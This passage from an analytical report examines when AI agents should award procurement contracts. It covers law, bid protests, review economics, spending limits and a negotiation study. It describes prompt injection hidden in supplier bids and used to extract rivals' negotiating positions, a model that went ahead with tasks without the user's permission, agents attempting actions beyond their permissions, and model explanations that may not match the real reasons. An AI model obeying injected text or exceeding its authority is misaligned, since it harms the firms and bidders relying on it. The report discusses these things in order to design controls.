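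American practice can be just as strict. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal awards, considered one in *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026). Salient had lost a $472 million cloud-computing order to Omni Fed and complained that Omni had never held a federal cloud contract worth more than $10 million. GAO replied that the invitation had not asked for the value of past contracts, so the evaluators could leave it out. They had judged scale in other ways, such as by comparing the 600 developers served by one of Omni's earlier projects with the 200 to 500 the agency expected.

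According to the agency, people made that evaluation, and they did not take into account a fact that many private buyers would have wanted to know. The argument that a person can consider facts outside the scoring criteria therefore applies best to private companies, where the same discretion also lets a manager favour a friend or the current supplier.

### Reasons for the losers

A bidder that has spent weeks on an offer wants to know why it lost, and whether anyone will listen if the buyer made a mistake. Those who want a person to make every award say the buyer owes the bidder an explanation and a hearing, and that the explanation should come from someone with the power to reconsider the decision.

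Software could easily give fuller reasons than most buyers do. It could send every loser its mark on each criterion, the winner's marks and the smallest change that would have reversed the result, even for a small purchase where a human buyer would send two lines. People have not set a high standard for giving reasons. Spahiu studied 30 decisions of Albania's commission for procurement complaints and lists a lack of reasons first among the main problems. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January ruling in which the US Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it.

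A full explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for the decision. With a fixed rule or an optimiser, the buyer can show the calculation that produced the award. A language model's explanation may not match the reason for its decision. Suppose a model gives B 85 for quality and writes that B lost marks because its delivery plan names no backup carrier. The model may have produced that sentence because evaluations usually contain sentences like it, while the mark depended mostly on how polished the bid was. The firm can test this by adding a backup carrier to B's bid and having the model mark it again many times. If the average mark stays at 85, the missing carrier was not the reason, and B would waste money finding one.

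Human evaluators also make up reasons for choices they have already made, and nobody can rerun their evaluations. But they can answer questions about their reasons and may withdraw them under pressure. Roe and Turnipseed quote the legal scholar Tillipman, who warns that an agency relying on an opaque system may be able to show "what the tool produced, but not why" its output amounts to reasoned judgement. They recommend keeping each version of the output, the passages it relied on and a note of whether the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected it. These records would show how the reviewer handled the model's mark, but not necessarily why the model gave it.

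The power to reconsider is easier to provide, since only bidders who complain need it. A firm could let the agent choose every winner and let a manager reopen any award. The firm would have to wait a few days before issuing the order, because after that the manager might only be able to apologize to the losing bidder.

### Somebody to blame

When a person makes an award and it goes badly, the firm knows whom to question. That person knows this beforehand and so has a reason to take care, which software lacks because it has no job to lose. Revilla and Saenz hold the company, not the software, responsible for an AI tool's mistakes, but that leaves open who inside the company should answer for them.

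The usual reply is that whoever set the policy can take the blame. If the head of purchasing lets an agent spend up to $50,000 with suppliers nobody has checked, and one of them never delivers, the fault is plainly hers. She may deserve more blame than a clerk who approved the order, because she had months to think about the limit.

This works less well when the agent misapplies a sensible policy. If the agent misread a warranty clause, the fault might lie with the vendor, the employee who tested the product or the supplier who sent a poor scan, and each can blame the others. Roe and Turnipseed quote a warning about this "diffusion of moral responsibility".

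Requiring a person to sign each award focuses blame on the signer but doesn't give them any more control over the result. A clerk who must approve 200 awards a day is easy to blame for a mistake but may have had no real chance of finding it. The argument therefore supports having a person make the award only where that person has the time and information to refuse. A later section covers how the law divides responsibility.

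### One mistake, thousands of contracts

A tired buyer may misread one bid, but an agent wrongly set to treat weekly prices as monthly ones will misjudge every bid with a weekly price until someone notices.

A single fault can make many of an agent's awards wrong, and this risk matters even if the agent is usually more accurate than a person. Suppose a company makes 5,000 awards a year. Its buyers get 4% of them wrong, mostly for unrelated reasons. An agent gets 2% wrong in a normal year, but in one year out of twenty, a faulty setting makes 40% of its awards wrong while the fault lasts.

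| Who makes the awards | Wrong awards, normal year | Wrong awards, bad year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Agent, fault lasts all year | 100 | 2,000 | 195 |
| Agent, fault found after a month | 100 | 258 | 108 |

The agent is clearly better than the buyers if someone finds the fault within a month, but if the fault lasts all year, the agent is hardly better on average and the company has to survive a year with 2,000 bad contracts.

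Approving awards one at a time may be a poor way to notice a repeated error. Each award can look reasonable on its own, and the error may appear only when someone sees that one supplier has won 30 competitions in a row. A weekly check across all awards could find this sooner and at lower cost. Buyers also share errors, such as when they all follow the same outdated price list, though they are less likely than AI agents to make the same mistake at the same time. Roe and Turnipseed themselves assign supervision, rather than prior approval, to repetitive tasks whose small errors could add up, as long as the tasks don't involve choosing the winner.

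They worry more that errors could repeat across a whole market. Contractors increasingly use AI to write proposals that closely match an agency's criteria, while agencies use AI to read them. If both sides' tools learn from past winners, proposals may become more alike, and the agencies' software may give lower scores to anything unfamiliar. New firms would suffer most, although the bias could also run against established ones, according to the paper. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

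Having a person make the final decision would not necessarily solve this problem. If AI has polished ten proposals into near-identical prose, a human reader can learn little from them about which firm can do the work. The reader would learn more from a demonstration or an interview. In the Salient competition, the agency graded three quality factors, two of which were oral presentations.

### Who must decide under American law

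Federal purchasing law comes close to requiring that a person make the award. In a large negotiated competition, a board of evaluators reports on the proposals and a designated official, the source selection authority, chooses the winner. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, has long required that choice to be the official's own "independent judgment", even when the official relies on other people's reports. The official must also document the decision.

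Another rule reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government employees, and Roe and Turnipseed cite it as requiring direct human involvement in source selection. The rule was written mainly to stop agencies from hiring private contractors to make government decisions, not with software in mind. But a 1998 statute defines these functions as so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them, and an AI agent is not a federal employee.

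The government is now rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) under an executive order of April 2025. Agencies have been adopting new text as "class deviations", interim departures from the old rules, and the General Services Administration has done so for Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts. Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, report that the rule-makers plan twelve formal proposals and have published the first four. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, these include Part 7, which contained the rule on inherently governmental functions.

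The old citations are therefore unreliable. Lawyers still cite FAR 15.308 for the duty of independent judgement, but *Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) shows that evaluation and award are now in subpart 15.2, while 15.3 covers what happens after the award. Roe and Turnipseed likewise cite the other rule by its old number, 7.503(c)(12). Practitioners still treat both duties as binding. Until the final rules appear, a bidder relying on either duty should check the wording that governs its own competition.

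Neither duty prevents agencies from using AI in the earlier work. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) reports that no specific acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a competition in which US Special Operations Command reserved all final judgements for officials but allowed AI to highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. The law firm objects that these findings are essentially the whole basis for an award when an agency weighs quality against price. An official who accepts the findings without checking them has only formally made the award.

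### Protests about AI evaluation

Two losing bidders raised the AI issue in 2026, and neither won on it. Salient alleged that software had evaluated its bid for the cloud-computing order. The agency answered that "human evaluators" had done the work, Salient did not respond, and GAO treated the allegation as abandoned. Salient would probably have lost anyway, because its price was almost $78 million higher than Omni's and GAO found that even top marks would not have given it a substantial chance of winning.

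TRAX International got further in challenging its loss of a contract worth about $450 million to support work at White Sands Missile Range. The winner, Southwest Range Services, charged $29.4 million more. GAO denied TRAX's protest in May 2026, finding that the Army had wrongly recorded a weakness in TRAX's proposal but that the error was harmless. TRAX then filed a complaint in the Court of Federal Claims, calling the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked (quoted in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, 2026). The Army said its source selection authority had not used AI. TRAX replied that this official had simply adopted the board's findings.

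The Army had run three proposals through an AI platform called FAST TRACK, supposedly to test whether it would be useful in future competitions. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* gives the fullest account of what followed. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the reports and had found it unusable. Later declarations showed that the contracting officer and two board members had also received the reports on TRAX and the winner. The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the official record because officials had considered them, whether or not they relied on them.

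Several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that someone copied from a tool the board had called unusable. But the evaluations of TRAX and the winner had minimal overlap with the report, and TRAX could not link the software to any error in the findings it challenged. The court rejected the challenge in a decision it reissued publicly on 22 September. According to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*, the court held that "more is needed" to prove improper reliance.

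A month earlier, the lawyer Ira Rushing had told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced. The ruling puts more of the burden on the losing bidder, who has to connect the AI to a particular error. But the dispute over disclosure continues. On 5 October, the court asked for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government lawyers to explain misstatements about the Army's use of AI on proposals, apparently in the same case.

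The next bidder may find it harder to get evidence. The Special Operations Command tool does not save its reports, according to Burr & Forman, and the TRAX ruling does not require agencies to keep every AI analysis. Evaluators may also use chatbots without permission, which the National Law Review calls "shadow AI". The Army is expanding its use of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Army Fast-Tracks Procurement With AI* reports that one Army office expected to fund two AI tools for source selection in fiscal year 2026.

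A bidder may do better to challenge the agency's reasoning than its software. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts in the rest of its title that the first successful protest will probably be decided on a failure to document, and the Army's defeat in January gives that prediction some support. If the record doesn't explain how officials reached their ratings, the bidder may not need to prove that AI wrote them.

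### Europe's pause before signature

EU law protects bidders mainly through duties on the public buyer. The main procurement directive requires equal treatment, which, as Spahiu explains, limits what a buyer may discuss with bidders after the deadline. The buyer may ask a bidder to clarify its bid documents or supply one that confirms an existing fact (*Manova*), but may not let it submit what amounts to a new offer (*Archus and Gama*). An agent that tries to help one company by inviting it to repair a weak bid could therefore make the award unlawful.

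Public buyers must also give losing bidders reasons, and for larger contracts they must generally wait before signing. This wait, called the standstill period, normally lasts at least ten days when the buyer notifies bidders electronically. It follows from the *Alcatel* judgment of 1999, in which the Court of Justice held that bidders must be able to challenge an award effectively before the buyer signs the contract, because a complaint made afterwards may come too late to stop a breach.

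None of these duties expressly requires a human to choose the winner. A public authority could argue that an agent may do so if it applies the published criteria, gives its real reasons and waits out the standstill before issuing the order, a delay that a private firm might not require. People would still have to deal with complaints, and the system would have to work well enough for bidders to make them. Albania's complaints commission found in 2025 that technical failures in an electronic procurement system could undermine a bidder's right to complain.

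National law may be stricter than the EU procurement directive about who exercises public power, so an AI agent's award could comply with the directive and still be unlawful under national law. In its remarks about Diella, for instance, the Albanian court placed responsibility on the official or body that holds the power.

### Why private companies are freer

Private companies mostly have none of these duties because they are spending their owners' money. The law generally lets them choose suppliers for good or poor reasons, and a losing bidder has no right to an explanation. If a company chooses badly, its profits suffer and its owners can replace the managers. Taxpayers can't take their money elsewhere, so lawmakers let losing bidders challenge public buyers' decisions.

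Fraud and competition laws still apply to private purchases, and EU procurement rules cover some private utilities that hold special or exclusive rights. A company that publishes rules for a competition may also bind itself to follow them.

Revilla and Saenz say that rules such as the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act require human oversight of sensitive decisions, and that AI must not send contracts to suppliers without human approval. Their claim seems too broad. Their examples of sensitive decisions concern employment, housing and healthcare, which have little to do with one company buying cardboard boxes from another. The data protection rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so they might help a sole trader who loses a bid but not a limited company. Revilla and Saenz acknowledge that requirements for dealings between businesses may be "less defined", and recommend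 that companies disclose their use of AI and set up procedures for review and redress.

A private firm that has a person make every award is therefore usually making a business choice. It could also adopt the standstill period from public procurement law without adopting the rest of that law. Waiting two days before issuing an order would delay the purchase slightly but give a losing bidder time to point out that the agent had misread its price.

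## The case for dividing authority by value and risk

Firms rarely give all their employees the same power to spend. A junior buyer may sign for stationery, while a contract for a new warehouse goes to the board. A firm can treat an AI agent similarly, letting it award small, routine contracts that are easy to undo and having it escalate the rest. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) defines such a limit as the point above which an employee or a software agent must get a person's approval. In Rijo's example, an agent with a $20,000 limit has to stop when it tries to buy $25,000 of television advertising.

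Much of the purchasing trade supports some version of dividing authority by value and risk. Tungsten Automation, which sells invoicing software, would automate routine supplier payments and have people review payments that are large or involve unusual countries, according to PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began letting companies give agents a budget and rules for buying software on its marketplace. UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement* adds that the rules can restrict an agent to certain categories and send some purchases to a person. An executive at Vanta, a compliance software company, expects agents to handle small, high-volume purchases alone and people to keep approving major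 deals.

Bain & Company, a consultancy, would give agents routine decisions that depend on data, and leave strategic trade-offs, complex negotiations and ethical judgements to people. But its list of routine decisions includes "sourcing", which can mean choosing a supplier of paper clips or of aircraft engines. Dividing decisions by dollar value is cruder than dividing them by type, but a program can check whether a purchase is under a dollar limit.

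### The usual limits

A firm normally needs more than one limit, because a cheap contract can still be risky. The table gives six common limits, with invented figures.

| What the limit concerns | The agent escalates if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | The contract is worth over $50,000 | A mistake costs more |
| Category | The goods are not on an approved list | Some goods are hard to specify, or could stop a factory if faulty |
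| New supplier | The winner has not delivered to the firm before | The firm has no record of its work |
| Number of bids | Fewer than three suppliers bid | The best of two offers may still be a bad one |
| Narrow margin | The winner leads by less than two points | A small scoring error could change the result |
| Contract length | The contract runs for over 12 months | The firm is stuck with a mistake for longer |

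Oracle's sample policy already has limits on category, amount and number of bids.

The limit on new suppliers favors the current supplier, a bias that supporters of delegation wanted the agent to remove. If an award to the current supplier goes through in minutes and an award to a newcomer waits a week for a manager, staff in a hurry will prefer the current supplier. A firm can avoid most of the delay by checking newcomers before it invites their bids.

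None of these limits directly measures how hard an award would be to undo. Playtech's *Agenții AI primesc bugete și obiective*, a Romanian article about agents with budgets, suggests dividing authority by reversibility as well as by the type of action, its value and its recipient. Price is a poor guide to reversibility. In an example from an AWS executive, an agent working on a company website picks an outside login service, such as Okta, and pays for one month. The company can easily cancel at first, but once its customers log in through the service, switching to a rival means rebuilding part of the site.

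FedScoop's commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes that US government agencies let AI agents with tightly limited access take reversible actions. Agents whose decisions have legal or financial consequences would need independent evaluation first. Read strictly, this requirement covers almost every award, since even a small purchase order creates a debt. A private firm might reasonably be less strict and treat a purchase as reversible if it can cancel before delivery at a small, known cost.

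### An approval design for purchasing agents

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes in more detail how escalation could work. It proposes building software around AI agents, with a written specification of what each agent may do. A separate software layer, called the agent mesh, sits between the agents and the tools, data and outside systems they use. The mesh can allow an action, block it, alter it (for example by removing confidential details) or pause it until a person decides.

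One of their examples is a purchasing system with three agents. A procurement agent evaluates offers and negotiates, an analytics agent assesses the market and suppliers' reliability, and an inventory agent tracks stock. Routine reorders go ahead without approval. If a supplier proposes an exclusive multi-year contract that exceeds the procurement agent's limit, the mesh stops the agent's recommendation and sends it to the procurement director. The director sees the proposed terms, evidence about the supplier, market analysis and the rule that triggered the escalation, and can approve, reject or change the deal. The mesh also checks outgoing messages so that the agent doesn't tell a supplier that the buyer has almost run out of a component.

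The system can tighten these limits over time. If, over a quarter, the agent repeatedly comes close to breaking confidentiality with new suppliers or accepts unusually narrow margins from them, the system can reduce the amount the agent may commit or require a person to review every new supplier. It cannot go beyond the written specification, and changing that requires separate authorisation. Without that restriction, an agent that had a lucky quarter might end up with a bigger budget than anyone intended.

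Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran the purchasing example 25 times with a deliberate fault that showed every agent all the system's tools. The agents attempted 86 actions outside their permissions, and the mesh stopped them all. But a script approved every request for human review, so the test is no evidence about human judgement, and the researchers don't offer it as an evaluation of security. Each run paused for review 9.3 times on average. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that people review less well when requests are too frequent or rushed, so a firm that ran such a system all day would have to limit how often its rules call for review.

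### When a review pays for itself

A ten-minute approval costs only a small part of what a firm saves by negotiating a typical small contract, as the earlier estimate for Walmart's bot showed. But the approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer prevents more loss than the review costs.

Suppose a contract is worth V. The agent's choice is wrong with probability p, and a wrong award costs the firm a share l of the contract's value. Without a review, the firm can expect to lose V × p × l. A reviewer who catches a share q of wrong awards prevents an expected loss of V × p × q × l.

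The reviewer will also overturn some good choices. The agent is right with probability 1 − p. If the reviewer overturns a right choice with probability r, and doing so costs a share m of the contract's value, the expected loss from this is V × (1 − p) × r × m. If the review itself costs c, it pays when

V × [p·q·l − (1 − p)·r·m] > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer catches 40% of wrong awards, and a wrong award costs 10% of the contract. The reviewer also overturns 1% of right choices, at a cost of 5% of the contract. A review takes an hour and a half, which costs $90 at the $60 an hour used earlier. On a $100,000 contract, the reviewer prevents an expected loss of $200 and causes one of $47.50, so the firm is $62.50 better off after paying for the review. On a $20,000 contract, the review saves only $30.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even contract value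 is about $59,000.

If the catch rate is 10%, the break-even contract value rises to $3.6 million, because the reviewer prevents barely more loss than he causes. With a catch rate below 9.5%, review does more harm than good on a contract of any size. The table shows the contract value above which review is worth its cost at several error and catch rates, with the other figures unchanged.

| Agent's choice is wrong | Catch rate 10% | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 80% |
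|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | Never pays | $290,000 | $81,000 |
| 5% of the time | $3.6 million | $59,000 | $26,000 |
| 10% of the time | $164,000 | $25,000 | $12,000 |

The disagreement between the three positions is therefore partly about how often agents err and how often reviewers notice. Someone who thinks both are rare should delegate nearly everything, while someone who expects agents to err often and reviewers to catch most errors should want a person to approve most contracts, whatever their size. The case for dividing authority depends mainly on p and q, which a firm can measure. The next two sections consider the evidence on each.

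Rushing the reviewer can be a false economy. A ten-minute review costs $10 instead of $90, but if rushing cuts the catch rate from 40% to 10%, the break-even point rises to $400,000, almost seven times that of the slower review.

The formula also complicates the rule that close results go to a person. When two bids are close, the agent is more likely to pick the wrong one, but the mistake usually costs less. In the earlier example, B's half-point lead over A was worth about $1,100, or 1% of B's price. Tossing a coin between bids that differ in value by 1% has an expected loss of 0.5% of the contract, the same as a 5% chance of losing 10%. Escalating close results makes most sense when the scores are so unreliable that the bids may be much further apart than they look.

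### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the value of a contract as fixed, but staff can often choose it. To get around a $59,000 limit, an employee can split a $150,000 job into three requests of $50,000. An agent could produce the same result unintentionally by handling each request separately. A better rule applies the limit to everything the firm has committed to one supplier over a period such as a year. The order that triggers a review may be small, but the reviewer will then look at the whole account.

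Keeping that total is harder if the firm has several agents. Two agents that can each spend $50,000 with a supplier can spend $100,000 between them if neither has access to the other's orders. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that large companies will have agents running on different clouds and platforms, and doubts that the industry has fully solved how to govern them together.

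Dividing authority may also make people worse at their part of the work. Buyers learn what a fair price or a dubious delivery promise looks like from hundreds of ordinary purchases. If an agent takes over those purchases, new buyers will see only the exceptions, and over a few years buyers may catch fewer problems even if the system's settings stay the same. A firm could keep some small awards for its buyers to make by hand. This would take time, but it would also show how often the buyers and the agent choose differently.

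Most seriously, the formula ignores the possibility that one error can affect many awards. Suppose an agent makes 500 awards of $20,000 in a year, each too small to justify a $90 review. If a faulty setting makes 40% of them wrong and each wrong award costs the firm 10% of its value, the firm loses $400,000. Reviewing all 500 would have cost $45,000, and the first reviewer to recognise the fault would have saved the firm far more than the loss on one contract.

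### Checking a sample afterwards

Reviewers can find shared errors with less work by checking a random sample of awards after the agent has made them. If 2% of awards are wrong, the chance that all 150 awards in a sample are right is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. A sample of that size therefore reveals at least one wrong award about 95% of the time, if the checker recognises every error.

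If the checker recognises only 40% of errors, each check has a 0.8% chance of finding one, and the chance of finding at least one in the same sample falls to about 70%. Getting back to 95% would take 373 checks. At $90 each, those would cost about $34,000, compared with $450,000 for reviewing all 5,000 awards at the company in the earlier example.

Sampling finds large faults quickly. If 40% of awards are wrong, a sample of ten will reveal at least one wrong award more than 80% of the time, even if the checker recognises only 40% of errors. A firm that checked ten awards a week would probably get its first warning within two weeks, though someone would still have to work out that the fault was general. These checks also require the firm to have kept the bids and scores. According to Observer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep records of what their agents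 do.

Sampling is much worse at measuring p precisely enough to set a limit. Suppose a perfect checker finds three wrong awards in a sample of 150, or 2%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. With a catch rate of 40%, no contract would be worth reviewing if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, but the break-even point would be about $50,000 if it were at the top. Measuring an error rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 checks, so most firms will have to set their first limits by judgement and adjust them as results come in.

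Checking a sample of contracts after they are awarded also comes too late for the contracts in the sample. The firm may be able to cancel a bad one, but the check mainly benefits later awards. That is tolerable for printer paper but much less so for a ten-year lease, which is another reason to have a person award long contracts.

### Authority and effort

The catch rate depends partly on how hard reviewers try, which may depend on how much authority they have. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses an economic model in which an employer must give a decision to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the employer wants, since the employee has his own preferences. But the employee can find out how much each option is worth if he makes the effort, and he has less reason to make it if the AI will decide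 anyway.

In the model, an employer who wants that effort is more likely to give the employee the decision. The employer also invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt one that is biased. A worse AI can help because a buyer has little reason to spend an afternoon checking an agent they know is almost always right, but good reason to look for evidence against one they expect to lean towards the wrong supplier.

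Miller (2020), writing about this research for Stanford's business school, draws the general lesson that giving AI systems too much authority can unintentionally reduce people's motivation. Miller also notes that these systems often handle unusual circumstances worse than people do, which is a separate argument for escalating odd cases.

If this is right, the break-even table was wrong to assume that p and q are independent. Suppose a software update cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 2%. An attentive reviewer then finds something wrong in far fewer awards, and may stop looking carefully. If his catch rate falls from 40% to 10%, review costs more than it saves on every contract. The firm still loses less to missed errors than before, 0.18% of contract value instead of 0.3%, but it may not realise that the review is no longer worth paying for if the reviewer is still signing everything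 on time.

The model supports dividing authority, provided that people actually decide the bids reserved for them. For large contracts, where the firm wants a buyer to investigate, the model implies that the firm does better by letting the buyer choose the winner than by having him approve the agent's choice. For small contracts, the firm doesn't want anyone to spend an afternoon investigating, so it loses little by letting the agent decide.

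This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how much less effort real buyers would make. Giving employees more authority also brings back the risk of favouritism, since they may prefer a friend's company. Few firms would deliberately buy a worse agent to keep their staff attentive. They could instead mix some awards they know to be wrong into those waiting for approval and reward the reviewers who find them, which would also let them measure q.

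### Keeping the limits outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to put the limit in its instructions, for example by telling it never to award more than $50,000. A language model will usually comply, but it reads that instruction alongside other text, including the suppliers' bids. A supplier could hide a sentence in its bid claiming that the limit doesn't apply to this contract. Security researchers call this prompt injection. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a competition between AI negotiators in which one entrant used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their private negotiating positions.

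A model may also exceed its authority without any such encouragement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor that November.

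The ordering system should therefore check the limit itself. As Playtech points out, a spending cap in the instructions helps the agent understand what the firm wants but is not a financial control. If the agent tries to issue an order for $60,000 against a limit of $50,000, ordinary software can compare the two numbers and block the order, regardless of the wording in a supplier's bid.

According to Observer, AWS chief executive Matt Garman has written that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions. Under this rule, an agent working for a buyer who can sign for $25,000 could not place a larger order. AWS also sells a tool that caps what each user or application spends on AI. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes Garman as saying that the budget is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". The tool limits computing bills, but a firm could control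 purchases in the same way.

Luo and Leon-Garcia note that fixed permissions and numerical budgets usually translate into exact rules, whereas limits that require judgement may need another AI model to apply them, which makes protection probable but not guaranteed. A firm should therefore prefer limits that a simple program can check, such as whether the supplier is on a list or the contract lasts more than 12 months. An instruction to escalate "anything unusual" may be a useful addition, but it depends on a model to recognise what is unusual.

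Even an exact rule can fail if it is applied to the wrong figures. Suppose a supplier quotes $5,000 a month for three years and the agent records this as a single payment of $5,000. The order falls under the $50,000 limit, although the contract is worth $180,000. The payment system can reduce the damage by refusing any invoice that would bring total payments above the amount on the order, so that somebody has to look at the contract when the second month's bill arrives.

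The check must also cover every way the agent can make a commitment. An agent with unrestricted email could bypass the ordering system by telling a supplier that it had won the $180,000 contract.

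## How well AI agents bargain and choose between bids

Spending limits keep an agent from committing too much money, but within them it can still strike a poor bargain or pick the wrong bidder. Bargaining is easier to measure than choosing between bids, because in a simple sale researchers can calculate beforehand how much there is to gain and how two sensible parties would share it. To judge an agent's choice between rival bids, somebody first has to decide which bid was best.

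### A bargaining game with a known answer

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models play a manufacturer and a retailer negotiating a sale. If we put the amounts in dollars, the manufacturer makes each unit for $30 and the retailer resells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The manufacturer considers high and low demand equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing an order quantity and a single payment for the whole order. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both earn nothing.

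If q is the quantity, T the payment and D the demand, the expected profits are

buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30q

The term E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell, since it can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, and the buyer will sell about 76 of them on average. Those sales bring in about $4,560 and the order costs $2,400 to make, which leaves $2,160 for the two sides to divide. A payment of $3,480 splits it evenly. A buyer with low demand who signed the same contract would expect to sell only 40 units and lose $1,080.

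Liang and Xu gave both agents the formulas and told them to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but didn't advise them on what to offer. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy, given what it can infer about the other. Parties who followed these strategies would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. In the core experiment's 2,160 negotiations, the language models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took 2.98 rounds.

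The whole programme included 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Liang and Xu sorted the nine models into three tiers.

| Tier | Models | Share of possible gains | Average rounds | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
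| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The strongest models took longest to agree, apparently because they made and rejected more proposals. In this game, an agreement loses value with each round. For a side with a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement in round three is worth 81% of the same agreement in round one. On this measure, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay, depending on how patient the researchers had told them to be. But a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a real company would lose.

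More importantly, nearly one in five negotiations between the weakest models ended in a contract that would have cost one side money, although both agents had been given the formulas and told to refuse such deals. Two of the three models in that tier, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, do not reason through a problem before answering, while the other seven models tested can. Liang and Xu link this to the two models' unreliability. The tier's average therefore covers very different models. The third, Gemini-2.5-Flash, captured 98.7% of the possible gains, slightly more than the flagship GPT-5.2, while GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6%.

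The flagships had no losses in the 720 core negotiations that each tier played, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a company that makes 5,000 contracts a year would make 20 bad ones.

Liang and Xu left out the protections that a company would normally put around such an agent, including human approval, escalation and databases for checking costs, because they wanted to observe the models' own behaviour. The 19.2% is therefore the rate without those protections, and a company could easily lower it. A few lines of ordinary software can calculate the profit on a contract and block any that loses money, with no person involved. The same protection does much less for awards, because there is no such formula for deciding whether a bidder's delivery plan is realistic.

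The agents' 98.9% agreement rate does not prove that they would do better than a human buyer with time for the job. The experiment had no human players, and Liang and Xu cite laboratory work by Davis and Hyndman in which people bargaining with private information also usually agreed, with little delay.

### Who gets the better of the deal

When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's side got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In the high-demand example above, the buyer would make $864 with OpenAI's models and $1,512 with Alibaba's.

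Pairing flagship models from different providers gave a better idea of how each would do against an unfamiliar model. Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller, although it captured almost all the possible gains when it played itself. Swapping buyer and seller roles between two providers' models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Within one provider's range, the stronger model did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

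A buying company usually cannot choose the software its suppliers use, so part of any saving it reports may be due to a supplier's compliant agent. Such an agent can also affect who wins, because some products bargain with every shortlisted bidder before the customer picks a winner. Suppose a company would pay up to $110,000 for a job that would cost supplier X $80,000 and supplier Y $85,000. The gain to be shared is $30,000 with X and $25,000 with Y. If X's agent keeps half of the gain, X's price is $95,000. If Y's agent keeps 27%, as Qwen's flagship did, Y's price is $91,750 and Y wins the contract despite its higher costs.

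X would have won an open auction at just under $85,000, the lowest price Y could afford. The company instead hired Y, the less efficient supplier, and paid $6,750 more than it needed to, but its records show a successful negotiation. Bargaining with several bidders would probably end between the auction price and the price the company paid, since a buyer with a rival offer can hold out for a lower price. The agents in Liang and Xu's game had no other offer to fall back on.

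The split depended most on how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the design produced. The provider and the model's strength mattered less. A firm can choose how patient its agent should be when it writes the agent's instructions, whatever its real deadlines. The best choice varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling, so a firm would have to test its own agent rather than just tell it to be patient.

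The study, dated July 2026, tested models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. It included no models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI, and none of OpenAI's later Astra models. Liang and Xu expect the figures for particular models to change as providers update those models.

### Anthropic's office markets

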